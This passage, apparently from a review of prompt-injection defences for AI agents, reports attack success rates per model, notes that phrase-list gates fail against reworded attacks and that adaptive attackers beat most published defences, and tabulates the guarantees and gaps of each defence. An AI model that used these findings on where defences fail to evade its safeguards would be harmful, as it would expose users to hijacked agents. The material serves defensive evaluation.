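| Instruction in the user's request | GPT-5 | 33% | 17% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 80% | 3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 10% |
| Same kind of attack, reworded | GPT-5 | 67% | 67% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 63% | 60% |
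| | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 57% |

The improvement for GPT-5 could be due to chance. Removing the gate on user requests brought the success rates on Qwen and Llama back up to 73% and 77%, so the other gates did not make up for its absence.

The tool-result gate blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models. But without the gate, four of those models had also resisted every attack, and Qwen had failed only twice. Hossain and colleagues traced what stopped each attack and found that, for undefended GPT-5, Microsoft's cloud filter accounted for 54 of 90 safe outcomes in tests of tool results and memory. A company that moved the same agent to another provider could lose this protection without changing its own software.

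The gates did not change accuracy on 30 maths problems, and each check took about 5 milliseconds. They rely on a fixed list of phrases, so rewording an attack made them almost useless.

### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks have often made defences look better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues note that all of these defences acted on the model or its text, through training, filters or markings.

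Systems outside the model have done better so far, but in fewer and weaker tests. Narisetty and colleagues, who sell security tools of this kind, retested Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack instead of 45.2%, and made about 15 times as many model calls. Hempel and colleagues report that attacks optimised against KAIROS succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent.

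CapLite's guarantee holds no matter how the attacker words the planted text, but it depends on the user being honest, which all these tests assumed.

### The defences against the four adversaries

"Guaranteed" means that the property follows from the design if the software works as intended. "Measured" means that only test results support the property, and "none" means that the defence adds no protection. The column for an adversary who controls nothing shows how much each defence hinders ordinary work.

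| Defence | Controls nothing | Controls user messages | Controls tool results | Controls both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Measured: some legitimate requests refused | Measured: good on plainly harmful acts in recent models | Measured: weak when the act looks harmless | Measured: 93.9% of VERA's attacks succeeded |
| Ranking instructions (GPT-5-Mini) | Measured: slightly worse chat | Measured: attackers broke 11.7% of tasks | Measured on fixed attacks | Untested |
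| Spotlighting (GPT-4.1) | Measured: almost no cost | None | Measured: no reduction | Untested |
| ChannelGuard | Measured: no loss on 30 maths problems | Measured: 3–17%, but 57–67% when reworded | Measured: 0% | Untested |
| CaMeL | Measured: 25–38% of tasks completed, against 59–83% undefended | None without company policies | Guaranteed: no added steps. Measured: 0–0.4% | Untested |
| CapLite | Measured: 28% of tasks, against 59% | None | Guaranteed: no changes involving recipients, amounts or accounts the user didn't state or confirm | None if the user states them |
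| SPILLWAY | Measured: 52% of tasks, against 54% | None | Guaranteed: address check, against free text only. Measured: 0 of 2,847 | None if the user names the target |
| KAIROS | Measured: 85% of tasks, against 83% | Guaranteed: refused actions have no outside effect. Untested: whether it refuses the right ones | Same guarantee. Measured: 2.7% | Same guarantee, otherwise untested |
| AgentVisor | Measured: small loss | Measured without tools, untested with them | Measured on handwritten attacks | Untested |
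| Withholding tools | Measured: 27% of tasks, against 65% | Guaranteed for acts that need those tools | Guaranteed for the same acts | Guaranteed for the same acts |
| Approval by the user | Interruptions | None | No guarantee: depends on what the user notices | None |
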